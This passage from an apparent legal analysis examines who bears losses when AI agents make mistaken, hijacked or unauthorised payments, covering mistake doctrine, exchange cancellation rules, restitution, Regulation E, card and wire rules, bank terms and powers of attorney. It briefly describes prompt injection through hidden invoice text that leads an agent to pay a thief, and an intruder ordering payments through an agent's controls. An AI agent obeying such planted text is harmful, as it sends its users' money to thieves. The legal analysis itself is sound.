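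The test works less well if the AI agent belongs to the side that profits. Suppose a shop accidentally lists the same equipment at $48, and a customer's AI agent buys twenty units. The developer trained the model long before the sale and knew nothing about it. The customer's knowledge is more relevant, because the majority also considered what the person running a program knew. If the customer told the AI agent to look for pricing errors, the test gives a sensible answer, since the majority required knowledge of a type of mistake, not of the particular one. But if the customer only asked for a bargain, nobody foresaw the purchase, and the customer would have a good chance of keeping the equipment, even if the AI agent had recorded in its log that the price was an obvious typing error.

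Academic critics of the trial decision had warned that people could escape the doctrine by making contracts through software. The majority replied that a programmer does not have to foresee a mistake in detail. That is a good answer when a programmer typed in the price, but not when nobody did. Mance's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the software works, so it suits language models better. Its drawback is that it makes completed trades less certain. The majority thought that traders who chose automated dealing, with no right to review the results, should accept them. That argument is stronger for professionals on an exchange than for a shop and a consumer's AI agent.

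Neither view binds a US court. Under US contract law, a party can generally get out of a contract it made by serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, unless the mistaken party had taken on the risk. That exception may be a problem for operators, because someone who lets an AI agent make contracts unsupervised, knowing that it sometimes errs, has arguably accepted the risk of its errors. Simple carelessness matters less. Mance cited a 1977 New York decision in which carelessness did not prevent relief, as long as the other party had not materially changed its position and no third party had acquired rights.

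### Trades that an exchange will cancel

Traders can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing in advance when an exchange may cancel a trade. Quoine had published a statement that it could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts did not accept that this statement was part of its contract with B2C2. US stock exchanges have rules that let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades.

Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) defines these as trades with an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. A member of the exchange, normally a broker, must complain in writing within 30 minutes of the trade. If the price is extreme, an official may accept a complaint up to 60 minutes after the trade. The exchange generally decides within 30 minutes of the complaint and voids the trade if the complaint succeeds. A trade usually qualifies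 only if its price differs from a reference price, normally that of the last sale before it, by at least the percentage in this table.

| Reference price | Market hours | Before and after market hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

The threshold is 10% if a complaint covers five to 19 securities that traded within five minutes, and 30% if it covers 20 or more. An AI agent that rebalances a whole portfolio at once could easily fall into either category.

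The market-hours column now has little practical use. A system called limit up-limit down sets price bands for almost all listed stocks from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern Time, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. The Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) describes a rule, harmonised with those of other US exchanges, under which trades inside the bands stand, with few exceptions. One exception covers faults in the exchange's own systems that cause trades outside the bands. Bloomberg's *NYSE says certain orders will be canceled after system issue* (2023) reports a fault at the New York Stock Exchange that affected more than 250 stocks. The exchange published a price range for each stock and said it would cancel trades outside that range.

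The SEC, the US securities regulator, approved similar bands, set at 20%, for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The exchanges expect them to start on December 6, 2026.

These rules deal with abnormal prices and do little about other mistakes. If an AI agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000 at the normal price of $40, the trade stands, even though the number of shares was plainly wrong. If it pays $45 for the same stock at 6 p.m., the 12.5% difference exceeds the threshold. But the customer must still notice the error and get the broker to complain by 6:30, so an operator who waits until the next morning to read the AI agent's logs will miss the deadline.

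### Errors made with someone else's machine

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the Arizona Legislature enacted as *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with another person's electronic agent if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly and take reasonable steps to return anything received, without having benefited from it. A shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into an automated order system with no confirmation screen could use this right.

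The firm in (a) could not use Section 10 to undo the transaction, because it is not an individual and the error came from its own software. A consumer whose AI agent orders the wrong thing is an individual, but the error is usually the agent's. Even a consumer who mistyped the instruction made the mistake while dealing with their own agent, not the shop's. In practice, Section 10 is more of a risk than a help to operators, because a customer who makes a mistake while ordering from a firm's AI sales agent may be able to withdraw if the agent never asked for confirmation.

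Firms can also use another part of Section 10. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The firm could agree with its suppliers, for example, that both sides will check the amount on every electronic order. But the firm benefits only if it carries out its own check, and a proper check would often catch the error first.

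### Money paid by mistake

A person who pays money by mistake can usually claim restitution, which requires the recipient to return a benefit they had no right to. The recipient has a defence if they relied on the payment and changed their position so much that returning the money would be unjust. A separate defence, discharge for value, protects a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a debt without notice of the mistake. A judge in the Citibank case described this second defence as a narrow exception to the general rule (Park, 2022).

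The Second Circuit's *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022) shows how narrow it is. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal account. That required entries in three fields, but the staff filled in only one, and three people approved the transaction. The on-screen warning that funds would leave the bank did not include the amount, and the employee who saw it clicked "yes" because he expected the interest to go out. Citibank sent the lenders an additional $894 million of its own money.

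Citibank discovered the mistake the next morning and began asking for the money back that afternoon. Some of the lenders' managers returned about $385 million, but ten others kept about $500 million. Revlon was thought to be deeply insolvent, its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, and repayment was not due for another three years. The trial court let the managers keep the money because Revlon owed it to the lenders.

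The appeals court disagreed on two grounds. The lenders were not yet entitled to repayment, and they had notice of the mistake. Under New York law, recipients have notice if the facts would lead a prudent person to inquire and a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the truth. The loan agreement required advance notice of any early repayment, and the lenders had received none. None of the ten managers had called Citibank or Revlon to ask. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which Banque Worms, a lender, kept nearly $2 million that another bank had sent it by mistake. In that case, the debt was already due, and Banque Worms had no reason to suspect an error.

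The supplier in (a) has a much weaker case than Revlon's lenders, who would have been entitled to the money eventually. The fund did not owe the extra $43,200, so discharge for value cannot cover it, and the supplier had notice of the mistake from its own invoice.

The supplier would have a stronger case if the firm itself owed it $43,200 for earlier work and that debt was already due. If the supplier honestly took the payment as settling both bills, it could raise discharge for value as a defense. The members would then have to recover from the firm, because their money had paid the firm's debt.

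The members would also be worse off if the AI agent had agreed to a price of $48,000 before paying it. When Quoine claimed restitution as a fallback, the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected the claim because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts. The members would likewise have to defeat the contract on the ground of mistake before they could recover the money through restitution.

### Following the property into other hands

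Once a recipient has passed the money on, the owner may be able to trace it, which means identifying the property, or whatever somebody exchanged for it, in another person's hands. If the thief in (c) used the $50,000 to buy bitcoin, the members could claim the bitcoin. Their claim to a particular asset normally ends when someone buys it in good faith.

For ordinary money, this protection can be very strong. The Second Circuit discussed two New York cases in which fraud victims sued people who had received some of the stolen money in normal commercial transactions. The victims had to show that the recipients acted in bad faith, and grounds for suspicion were not enough. In a 1935 case, by contrast, a hotel had accepted money stolen from a guest as repayment of funds embezzled from it. The hotel's right to keep the money depended on whether its treasurer should have been suspicious and asked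 questions.

Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code protects honest buyers of many digital assets, which it calls controllable electronic records. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 12-102* defines a "qualifying purchaser" as someone who obtains control of the asset for value, in good faith and without notice of anyone else's property claim. Under the text from the New York State Senate, this purchaser takes the asset free of such claims (the take-free rule). According to The Transactional Lawyer's *Chart Based Summary of UCC Art 12* (2022), a holder has control only if it can enjoy substantially all the benefit of the asset, has the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control, and can identify itself as having these powers, for example by a cryptographic key.

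The thief in (c) gave nothing for the tokens, so he is not a qualifying purchaser. A friend who received them as a gift would not qualify either. A stranger who bought them at the market price on an exchange would probably qualify, and the members could then claim only the price the thief had received. Anyone who later obtained the tokens from the honest buyer would also be safe, because a purchaser gets all the rights the previous holder had.

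On some blockchains, a transfer deletes one record and creates another, so a victim might argue that the buyer's record derives from a different one that the victim still owns. New York bars such claims against a qualifying purchaser under any legal theory, according to FindLaw's *UCC § 12-104*. Slides published by the Maine Legislature explain that the take-free rule covers the digital record but, apart from certain rights to payment, generally not other property that the record represents. A buyer of a stolen token that represents a gold bar could therefore own the token without owning the gold. Article 12 does not cover bank deposits.

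An AI agent that buys stolen tokens raises the same difficulty as the agent that bought the underpriced equipment. The listing may contain clear signs of theft that no human at the buyer's firm has seen. If the buyer still counts as honest, firms have an incentive to leave such purchases to software and not look at the listings.

### Whether anyone can actually reverse the transfer

Having a right to recover money is different from being able to get it. Quoine kept its exchange's ledger, so it could reverse the trades within a day, although it had no right to do so. The members in (c) have a clear right to the money, but a public blockchain normally has no operator who can reverse a confirmed transfer. A court cannot move the tokens without the private key, and can only give orders to people and companies it can identify and reach.

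In (a), the finality of the original transfer hardly matters, because the supplier can make a new payment of $43,200. A solvent supplier that is easy to find will probably do so. The firm should ask for the money immediately and in writing, because the supplier can then hardly claim that any excess it spends later was spent innocently. Citibank recovered part of its money by asking. It filed its first lawsuit six days after the payment, and the court quickly prohibited the remaining recipients from disposing of the money.

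In (c), the firm can follow the transfers on the public ledger, which shows wallet addresses but not names. Its best chance is that the thief sends the tokens to an exchange that has identified its customers. The firm can ask that exchange to freeze the account, then ask a court to order it to disclose the customer's name and hand over the tokens. The issuers of some tokens can also freeze them at a particular address. Suppose the thief has sold $30,000 worth to honest buyers and left $20,000 in an exchange account. The members can recover the $20,000 if the firm acts before he withdraws it. They also have a valid claim against the thief for the other $30,000, but they cannot find him.

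There are no grounds for reversing the forty trades in (d), because the AI agent bought what it meant to buy, at market prices, from sellers who did nothing wrong. The full $500,000 loss therefore remains.

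## Claiming the money back from a bank or card issuer

An owner who cannot get the money back from the recipient may be able to get it from the bank or card issuer that sent it. US law has separate refund rules for consumer bank accounts, credit cards and business transfers, so the same theft can cost the owner $50 or $50,000 depending on how the money moved. No refund rule normally covers a transfer made directly from a crypto wallet. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed extending the rules for consumer bank accounts to some accounts that hold stablecoins and other digital assets, but withdrew the proposal in May.

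These rules mainly cover payments the customer did not authorise. They do not compensate anyone for bad investments, such as the forty trades in (d).

### Consumer bank accounts

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic payments from an account that a person holds mainly for personal, family or household purposes. These payments include debit card purchases, online bill payments and Zelle transfers, but generally not wire transfers. The regulation does not cover the fund's bank account because the fund is not a consumer, even if all 400 of its members are.

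A bank must refund an unauthorised transfer, apart from a limited amount the consumer may have to bear. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

If a consumer gives someone an "access device", that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised, even if the person takes more than the consumer allowed. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to make transfers, including a username and password. For example, if a woman gives her brother her debit card and PIN so that he can withdraw $100, and he withdraws $800, the bank does not have to refund the extra $700.

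She can end the exclusion by telling the bank that she no longer authorises her brother's transfers. Anything he takes after that is unauthorised, even if he still has the card. Someone whose AI agent has started making strange payments should therefore both stop the agent and tell the bank.

The consumer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly they report it:

- **Up to $50** if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card or login is lost or stolen.
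- **Up to $500** if the consumer takes longer. The increase covers only later transfers that the bank can show a prompt report would have prevented.
- **No limit** on transfers that happen more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer, if the consumer has still not reported it. The bank must again show that a report in time would have prevented them.

If a thief takes $50,000 in a single transfer before the consumer knows anything, and the consumer reports it three weeks later, the consumer still loses only $50 because an earlier report would not have saved the money. If the consumer ignores the statement and the thief takes another $20,000 on day 70, the consumer may bear the entire second loss.

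Carelessness does not increase these amounts. According to the regulation's official commentary, a consumer who writes the PIN on the card keeps the same protection. The bank must investigate a claim, normally within 10 business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally credits the account. If the dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the transfer was authorised.

### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

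Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and the exclusion applies only to a person who received the access device. Software is neither, so the exclusion at first seems not to cover an AI agent, which would help the consumer.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the AI agent is not a person, a court must decide who initiated the transfer. It may decide that the consumer did, using the agent as a tool, which is how the Restatement treats computer programs. The transfer is then not unauthorised. Or it may decide that the company running the agent did. That company is an organisation to which the consumer gave the login, so the exclusion applies. Either way, the consumer loses if the agent simply made a mistake.

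A consumer might have a stronger claim if the AI agent used its own token instead of the consumer's password. An access device must be something the consumer may use to make transfers, and a token that works only for the agent arguably does not qualify. If it does not, the exclusion would not apply, and a transfer beyond the agent's limits could be unauthorised if a court treated the company running the agent as the person who made the transfer.

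Banks and their advisers disagree about how much banks could owe. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warns from a law firm's perspective that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. Evotek's *AI Shopping Bots* summarises a white paper by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which suggests that the federal limits may not cover an AI agent's mistakes. In *AI in banking*, the software vendor Backbase applies the exclusion to shopping agents as it would to human helpers, but expects customers to turn to the bank anyway because they may have no remedy against anyone else. For ordinary mistakes, the wording of Regulation E favours the banks. Lande's warning is more convincing for AI agents that a thief has hijacked.

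### When a thief hijacks the AI agent

The consumer has the strongest claim when a thief steals the login from the AI agent and uses it directly. The thief is a person, has no authority, and did not receive the login from the consumer. The official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. The consumer should therefore get a refund, even though giving the login to an AI agent was unwise.

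The consumer also has a good case if an intruder breaks into the AI agent's controls and orders a payment, as reportedly happened to AIXBT. The intruder never had the bank login but still decided to pay and caused the transfer.

Prompt injection is a harder case. If the hidden text in (c) reaches a consumer's AI agent, the bank can compare the agent to a human bookkeeper who falls for a fake invoice. The exclusion applies to the bookkeeper's payment because the consumer gave the bookkeeper the login. The consumer can instead compare the agent to a home computer infected with malware. A transfer that a thief makes using malware is unauthorised, even though the victim's own computer sent it.

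The better comparison may depend on the text. The bookkeeper comparison fits an invoice with a false account number well, because that might fool any careful reader. Malware is the closer comparison if the invoice contained a command that no human could see, and the AI agent carried it out because it could not tell the invoice from its instructions. The consumer then has a reasonable argument, but a court could still say that the AI agent's operator gave it the login and must accept how it behaves.

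### Credit cards

A different federal law, the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. It limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the limit does not rise if the cardholder reports late. Some banks waive the $50. Wells Fargo, for example, promises customers zero liability for card transactions they did not authorise, provided they report them promptly.

The credit card rule, however, defines authority more broadly. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Because apparent authority counts, a private limit on the AI agent may not protect the cardholder.

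In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for certain flights. He used it to buy $89,025.87 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because giving him the card for one purpose gave him apparent authority to use it for another. Similarly, an AI agent given a card number to book economy flights would appear to have authority to book first class.

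Telling the issuer that an AI agent has lost permission may also achieve less than it does under Regulation E. In *Walker Bank & Trust v. Jones* (1983), a cardholder told her bank that she would no longer pay her estranged husband's charges. The Utah Supreme Court still held her liable, because he had a card in his own name and merchants had no reason to refuse it. Cancelling the agent's card or token is therefore safer than notifying the issuer.

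Whether or not the agent had authority to make the payment, cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. They usually do this by writing to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. If hidden text makes an AI agent pay a fake shop for equipment that never arrives, the cardholder can dispute the charge without showing who initiated the payment.

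Claiming the money back is less useful if the merchant delivers exactly what the AI agent ordered. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a family vacation with a $5,000 budget. The AI agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant provided what was booked, so it is fairly clear that the card issuer has little reason to refund the cardholder. Wagman argues that no rule clearly decides who should bear such a loss. That is true of the loss as a whole, since the developer and the booking platform may share the blame.

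OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, avoids some of these disputes by requiring the user to approve every purchase. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve existing card dispute rights. A user who has approved a purchase will find it hard to call it unauthorised, but the approval step gives them a chance to catch mistakes, such as flights on the wrong weekend. Wagman expects this step to disappear because it makes the AI agent little more than a faster checkout button. If it does, users will have less chance to catch mistakes and no more protection from them under the card rules than they have now.

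### Business transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wires and similar transfers, most of them involving businesses, that fall outside the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It has no $50 limit on the customer's liability. Who bears the loss depends largely on the security procedure that the bank and its customer agreed to use to check payment orders.

A customer must pay for an order that it authorised or that binds it under agency law. Otherwise, the bank normally bears the loss. The bank can shift that loss to the customer if the agreed security procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith, followed the procedure, and complied with any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders it could accept.

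To shift the loss back, the customer must finally prove that the order was not caused by anyone it had trusted with its payments, or by anyone who had got into its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled. The customer's fault is irrelevant, so a business whose password leaks from its own computer has trouble recovering the money even if it took every sensible precaution.

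Courts decide whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's size and usual payments, what it told the bank it wanted, what other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves sent $588,851 from a construction company's account. The bank asked security questions for every transaction over $1, which gave malware repeated chances to record the answers. The bank's software flagged the transfers as high-risk, but nobody there acted on the warnings. A federal appeals court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable.

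In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the customer failed to recover from its bank $440,000 that thieves had stolen using an employee's login. The customer had earlier declined the bank's offer of a system in which one employee entered a payment and another approved it. A firm that turns down a second approval so that its AI agent can pay invoices alone would be in much the same position.

Article 4A also covers mistakes. If the bank has agreed to use a procedure that detects errors, and the customer follows it but the bank does not, the bank may have to absorb an overpayment that the procedure would have caught. Many businesses will not have such an agreement. Under Citi's online terms (2026), for example, the bank checks whether a transfer request is properly authorised, but its procedures are not meant to detect errors in the customer's instructions.

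### The UK and the EU

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a consumer usually bears no more than £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU. But a consumer who acts fraudulently, or is grossly negligent in protecting login details, can bear the whole loss, and a bank may well argue that giving the login to an AI agent was grossly negligent. Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 when a scammer deceives them into making a bank transfer. The reimbursement rules assume that the scammer deceived the customer, so it is unclear whether they apply when the scammer deceived only the customer's AI agent. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament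 and the member states provisionally agreed on a similar but narrower reform, the Payment Services Regulation, which would require refunds when a scammer impersonates the customer's own bank. It has a long transition period, so the older rules still apply. The new refund right would cover a loss caused by the hidden text in (c) only if the thief had pretended to be the bank.

### How US banks responded in late 2026

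By October 2026, large US banks were finding AI agents in customers' online accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Many customers had given an agent their username and password, which broke the banks' terms.

Several banks then tried to keep the agents out. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase said it would block AI agents from client accounts, and that Bank of America and Citi announced their own restrictions. Citi still lets customers give some outside services read-only access. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) counted four major banks that turned away AI agents using customers' logins.

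The banks gave security and liability as reasons. According to Albu, JPMorgan mentioned the risk of thousands of "rogue agents" and is building its own tools to protect customers. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, at least until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants customers to be able to trace money that an AI agent has moved. In September, a group of banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

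Banks also have a financial reason to restrict AI agents. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an AI agent could automatically move spare cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The security concerns may still be valid, but this incentive is a reason not to assume that the restrictions exist purely to protect consumers.

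Some banks have also changed their terms to settle who pays when an AI agent gets past their blocks. In November, Citi added a section warning customers not to use outside AI agents. If a customer gives an agent their login anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions. The customer must monitor the agent. If the login leaks from the agent to somebody else, Citi treats that person's actions as authorised too.

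The new section does not apply to AI agents that Citi itself provides, though it does not promise to cover their mistakes either. Elsewhere in the agreement, Citi accepts liability, with exceptions, if it fails to complete a transfer in the correct amount. A customer could rely on that clause if a payment went wrong because Citi's own agent misread an instruction.

Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on November 24, the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. It can also block such tools. Customers who give another person access to their accounts are responsible for what that person does there, including through Wells Fargo's own AI tools. PNC and Citizens have reportedly told customers that they are also responsible for what outside AI agents do.

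### Whether the new terms are enforceable

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. The official commentary to Regulation E adds that no agreement can make a consumer bear more of the loss from an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. A bank therefore cannot settle whether a payment is legally authorised by calling it "authorised" in its terms.

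Many of the banks' terms on mistakes probably pass this test, because they resemble the existing exclusion. A consumer who gives a human helper the login already has to pay when that person exceeds the authority they were given. Wells Fargo's earlier terms also made customers responsible for transactions by human delegates that the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited it. But if a court decided that the exclusion did not cover AI agents, the new terms could not extend it to them.

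Citi's rule on leaked logins is much more doubtful. If a thief obtains a login from an AI agent, the consumer has neither authorised the thief nor given him the login, so Regulation E treats his transfer as unauthorised even if the consumer was careless. Citi makes an exception for applicable law, but only in the sentence about an AI agent's errors and excesses. For consumer accounts, a court would probably refuse to enforce the rule on leaks.

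Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether an AI agent's actions were authorised. This disclaimer may be acceptable if it means only that the bank need not check the agent's instructions before making a payment. It cannot excuse the bank from investigating after a consumer reports an unauthorised transfer. The terms also cannot remove the consumer's right to end the exclusion by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

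An unenforceable term can still deter customers from making a claim. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for AI agents were unfair. According to Albu, officials had earlier privately welcomed the access restrictions but thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise AI agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

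Business customers have less protection, but banks cannot override all of Article 4A by contract. Citi's terms make businesses responsible for unauthorised access by employees and third parties who use their logins. Citi could not rely on those terms to charge a customer for an unauthorised wire if it had failed to follow its own security procedure, because Article 4A does not let the parties waive that requirement.

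### Failures (a) and (c) in different accounts

Suppose the invoices in (a) and (c) come from a builder and the payer is a homeowner. The table compares what the homeowner could recover from the bank or card issuer with what the firm could recover if it had paid by wire from the fund's account.

| | (a) $48,000 paid on a $4,800 invoice | (c) $50,000 sent to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer bank account | Probably nothing | $49,950 if the thief counts as having made the transfer, otherwise nothing |
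| Consumer credit card | Possibly the extra $43,200 | At least $49,950 if the charge was unauthorised, or $50,000 if it was for something the thief never delivered |
| Business account, by wire | Nothing, unless the bank had agreed to check for errors | Probably nothing, if the bank followed a reasonable procedure |

In (a), the homeowner's bank followed the instruction it received, and the AI agent had permission to pay the builder, so the homeowner would have to ask the builder for the extra $43,200. If the homeowner paid by credit card, they may also be able to use their claim against the builder as a defence against the card issuer. This defence covers only the part of the charge that the homeowner has not yet paid, and generally only purchases made in the same state or within 100 miles of home. The homeowner must first try to settle the matter with the builder.

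The firm in (c) would have difficulty at every stage. The bank can argue that the payment was authorised, because the firm gave the AI agent its login to pay invoices. If the court decides the payment was not authorised, the bank can rely on the security procedure. The firm would then have to show that the thief had not got into its payment systems, which is almost impossible because he sent the money through the firm's own AI agent.

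The firm could protect itself in advance by giving the bank a written list of approved payees. If the bank accepted that restriction, it would probably refuse to pay a thief who was not on the list. If it sent the thief $50,000 anyway, it could not rely on the security procedure to make the firm bear the unauthorised payment.

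## Holding the operator to account for other people's money

If neither the recipient nor a bank returns the money, the members can still claim against the firm. They must show that the firm owed them a duty and broke it, and that the breach caused their loss. The firm's duties depend on the legal role in which it handled their money. One common role is that of an attorney under a power of attorney, a document that gives one person legal authority to act for another. The attorney need not be a lawyer.

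### Powers of attorney

Many US states have enacted versions of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law from NCCUSL, which also wrote UETA. A document can be a power of attorney without using that name, so an agreement that lets a firm trade for its clients may qualify. The Act covers only powers granted by individuals, and it excludes the delegation of voting or management rights in a company or other entity. In the fund example, it could apply to individual members who appointed the firm directly. If a member is a company, the firm would owe it similar duties under ordinary agency law.

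The attorney must be a "person", which the Act defines as an individual, a company, a public body or any other legal or commercial entity (section 102). Software is none of these, and Riedl and Desai point out that it also does not agree to act under the principal's control, as a legal agent must. If the members sign a document naming the firm, the firm is the attorney, no matter how much of the work its AI agent does.

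Section 114 imposes three duties that the document cannot remove. The attorney must act in good faith, meaning honestly, and must stay within the authority it received. It must also follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as it actually knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest.

Other duties apply unless the document changes them. The attorney must be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair its impartiality, keep records, and use the care, competence and diligence that attorneys ordinarily use in similar circumstances. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) makes record-keeping compulsory. The standard of care is hard to apply to AI agents because few attorneys have used them for long. If most fund managers let AI agents trade without review, a firm could cite that practice as evidence that it had been careful enough.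 This would be harder to argue for a firm that won its clients by advertising its expertise in AI, because a court must take an attorney's special skills into account.

A power of attorney can include an exoneration clause, which excuses the attorney from liability for a breach. Under section 115, the clause does not cover a breach committed dishonestly, with an improper motive, or with reckless indifference to the principal's interests, and it fails if the attorney obtained it by abusing the principal's confidence. Trust law can be more lenient. According to Family Wealth Report, South Dakota, Delaware, Tennessee and New Hampshire let the terms of a trust protect trustees from almost all liability.

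An attorney who breaks the Act must restore the property to the value it would have had without the breach (section 117). The attorney must also repay any legal fees taken from the principal's money for their own defense. Section 123 preserves claims under other laws.

Section 119 protects people who accept a notarised power of attorney in good faith. They can treat the attorney as acting within its authority unless they actually know otherwise. A business that works through employees is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. The Act does not deal with a business whose own AI agent handled the transaction, which leaves much the same gap as in *Quoine*. A seller who sees only a wallet address has not accepted any document and must rely on apparent authority instead.

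Section 120 requires banks and others to accept a notarised power of attorney, with exceptions. That duty concerns the attorney's authority, so it probably does not require a bank to give the attorney's software access.

Some acts, including making gifts and delegating the attorney's authority, need express permission in the document (section 201). If an attorney's AI agent gave away a client's tokens, as Lobstar Wilde gave away its own holding, the attorney would normally have exceeded its authority.

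### Whether handing over the key is a forbidden delegation

Few existing documents mention AI agents, so it matters a great deal whether giving one the key counts as delegation. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. An attorney may delegate its authority only if the document expressly allows it.
2. Delegating authority means letting someone or something else make the decisions that the principal entrusted to the attorney.
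3. An AI agent with the key decides which tokens to buy and which invoices to pay, and nobody at the firm reviews its decisions first.
4. The firm has therefore delegated its authority. Without express permission, it has broken the Act.

The opposing argument treats the AI agent as a tool:

1. An attorney can delegate authority only to a person.
2. An AI agent is not a person.
3. The firm has therefore kept its authority, and every transaction the AI agent signs is the firm's own.
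4. The firm must answer for each transaction as if it had made it by hand.

The two sides disagree about what delegation is. *Delegation Rights* (2026) gives the first side some support by distinguishing AI agents from conventional tools, which usually leave the user to decide on and carry out each transaction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Delegation by trustee* also supports that side, because it starts from a duty not to delegate acts of "judgment and discretion". That wording applies to trustees, but it focuses on the kind of decision involved.

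The text of the Power of Attorney Act supports the second argument, but not conclusively. The definition of an attorney includes "a person to which an agent's authority is delegated", and the rule on supervising delegates also refers to a person, but section 201, which contains the restriction, does not refer to one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat an AI agent as the instrument of whoever deploys it, but acknowledges that the comparison fits less well when the software decides whether, when and in what order to act. No court has yet ruled on the point.

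The tool argument seems better, especially as it fits the Act's definitions. The first argument has a good reason behind it, since people choose an attorney for that attorney's judgment and lose the benefit of it if software makes the decisions. But the duty to follow the principal's known expectations already protects them. If the firm knew that the members expected its managers to pick the investments, it broke that duty by leaving the choice to an AI agent, whether or not this was delegation. Members who joined a fund advertised as AI-run would have no such complaint.

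Treating the AI agent as the firm's tool also leaves the members with somebody to sue. Under section 114, an attorney that delegates to another person is not liable for that person's mistakes if it chose and monitored the person carefully. If a court extended this defence to software, a careful firm could escape liability for the AI agent's mistakes, and the members would have a claim only against a program. If the AI agent is a tool, the firm has not delegated anything and cannot use the defence.

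The analysis changes if another company runs the AI agent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood argue that a company offering an AI agent to customers may itself be their legal agent, with fiduciary duties, depending on its terms and how customers use the product. The firm would then have a person to delegate to. It might not need express permission, because a general grant of authority normally allows an attorney to hire a "discretionary investment manager" (section 203). Paying a developer only for access to a model is different, because the developer does not undertake to manage anyone's money.

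### How a trustee would review a model

Trustees, who hold property for the benefit of others, have more freedom to delegate. Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, which appears in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Delegation by trustee*, requires a trustee to use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the delegate, setting the terms, and periodically reviewing the delegate's actions. A trustee who does all this is not liable for what the delegate does wrong.

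US investment law for trustees has a similar test. Palkowski argues in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that this law lets trustees delegate to AI, because the Uniform Prudent Investor Act does not define "agent" and courts have focused on how carefully the trustee delegated. But under both statutes the delegate owes the trust a duty of reasonable care, which an AI agent cannot owe. The trustee's protection makes sense if the beneficiaries can sue the delegate instead. Some states are also more explicit about who can be a delegate. The New Hampshire text published in Counsel Stack's *New Hampshire Statutes* (2026) allows delegation "to any person".

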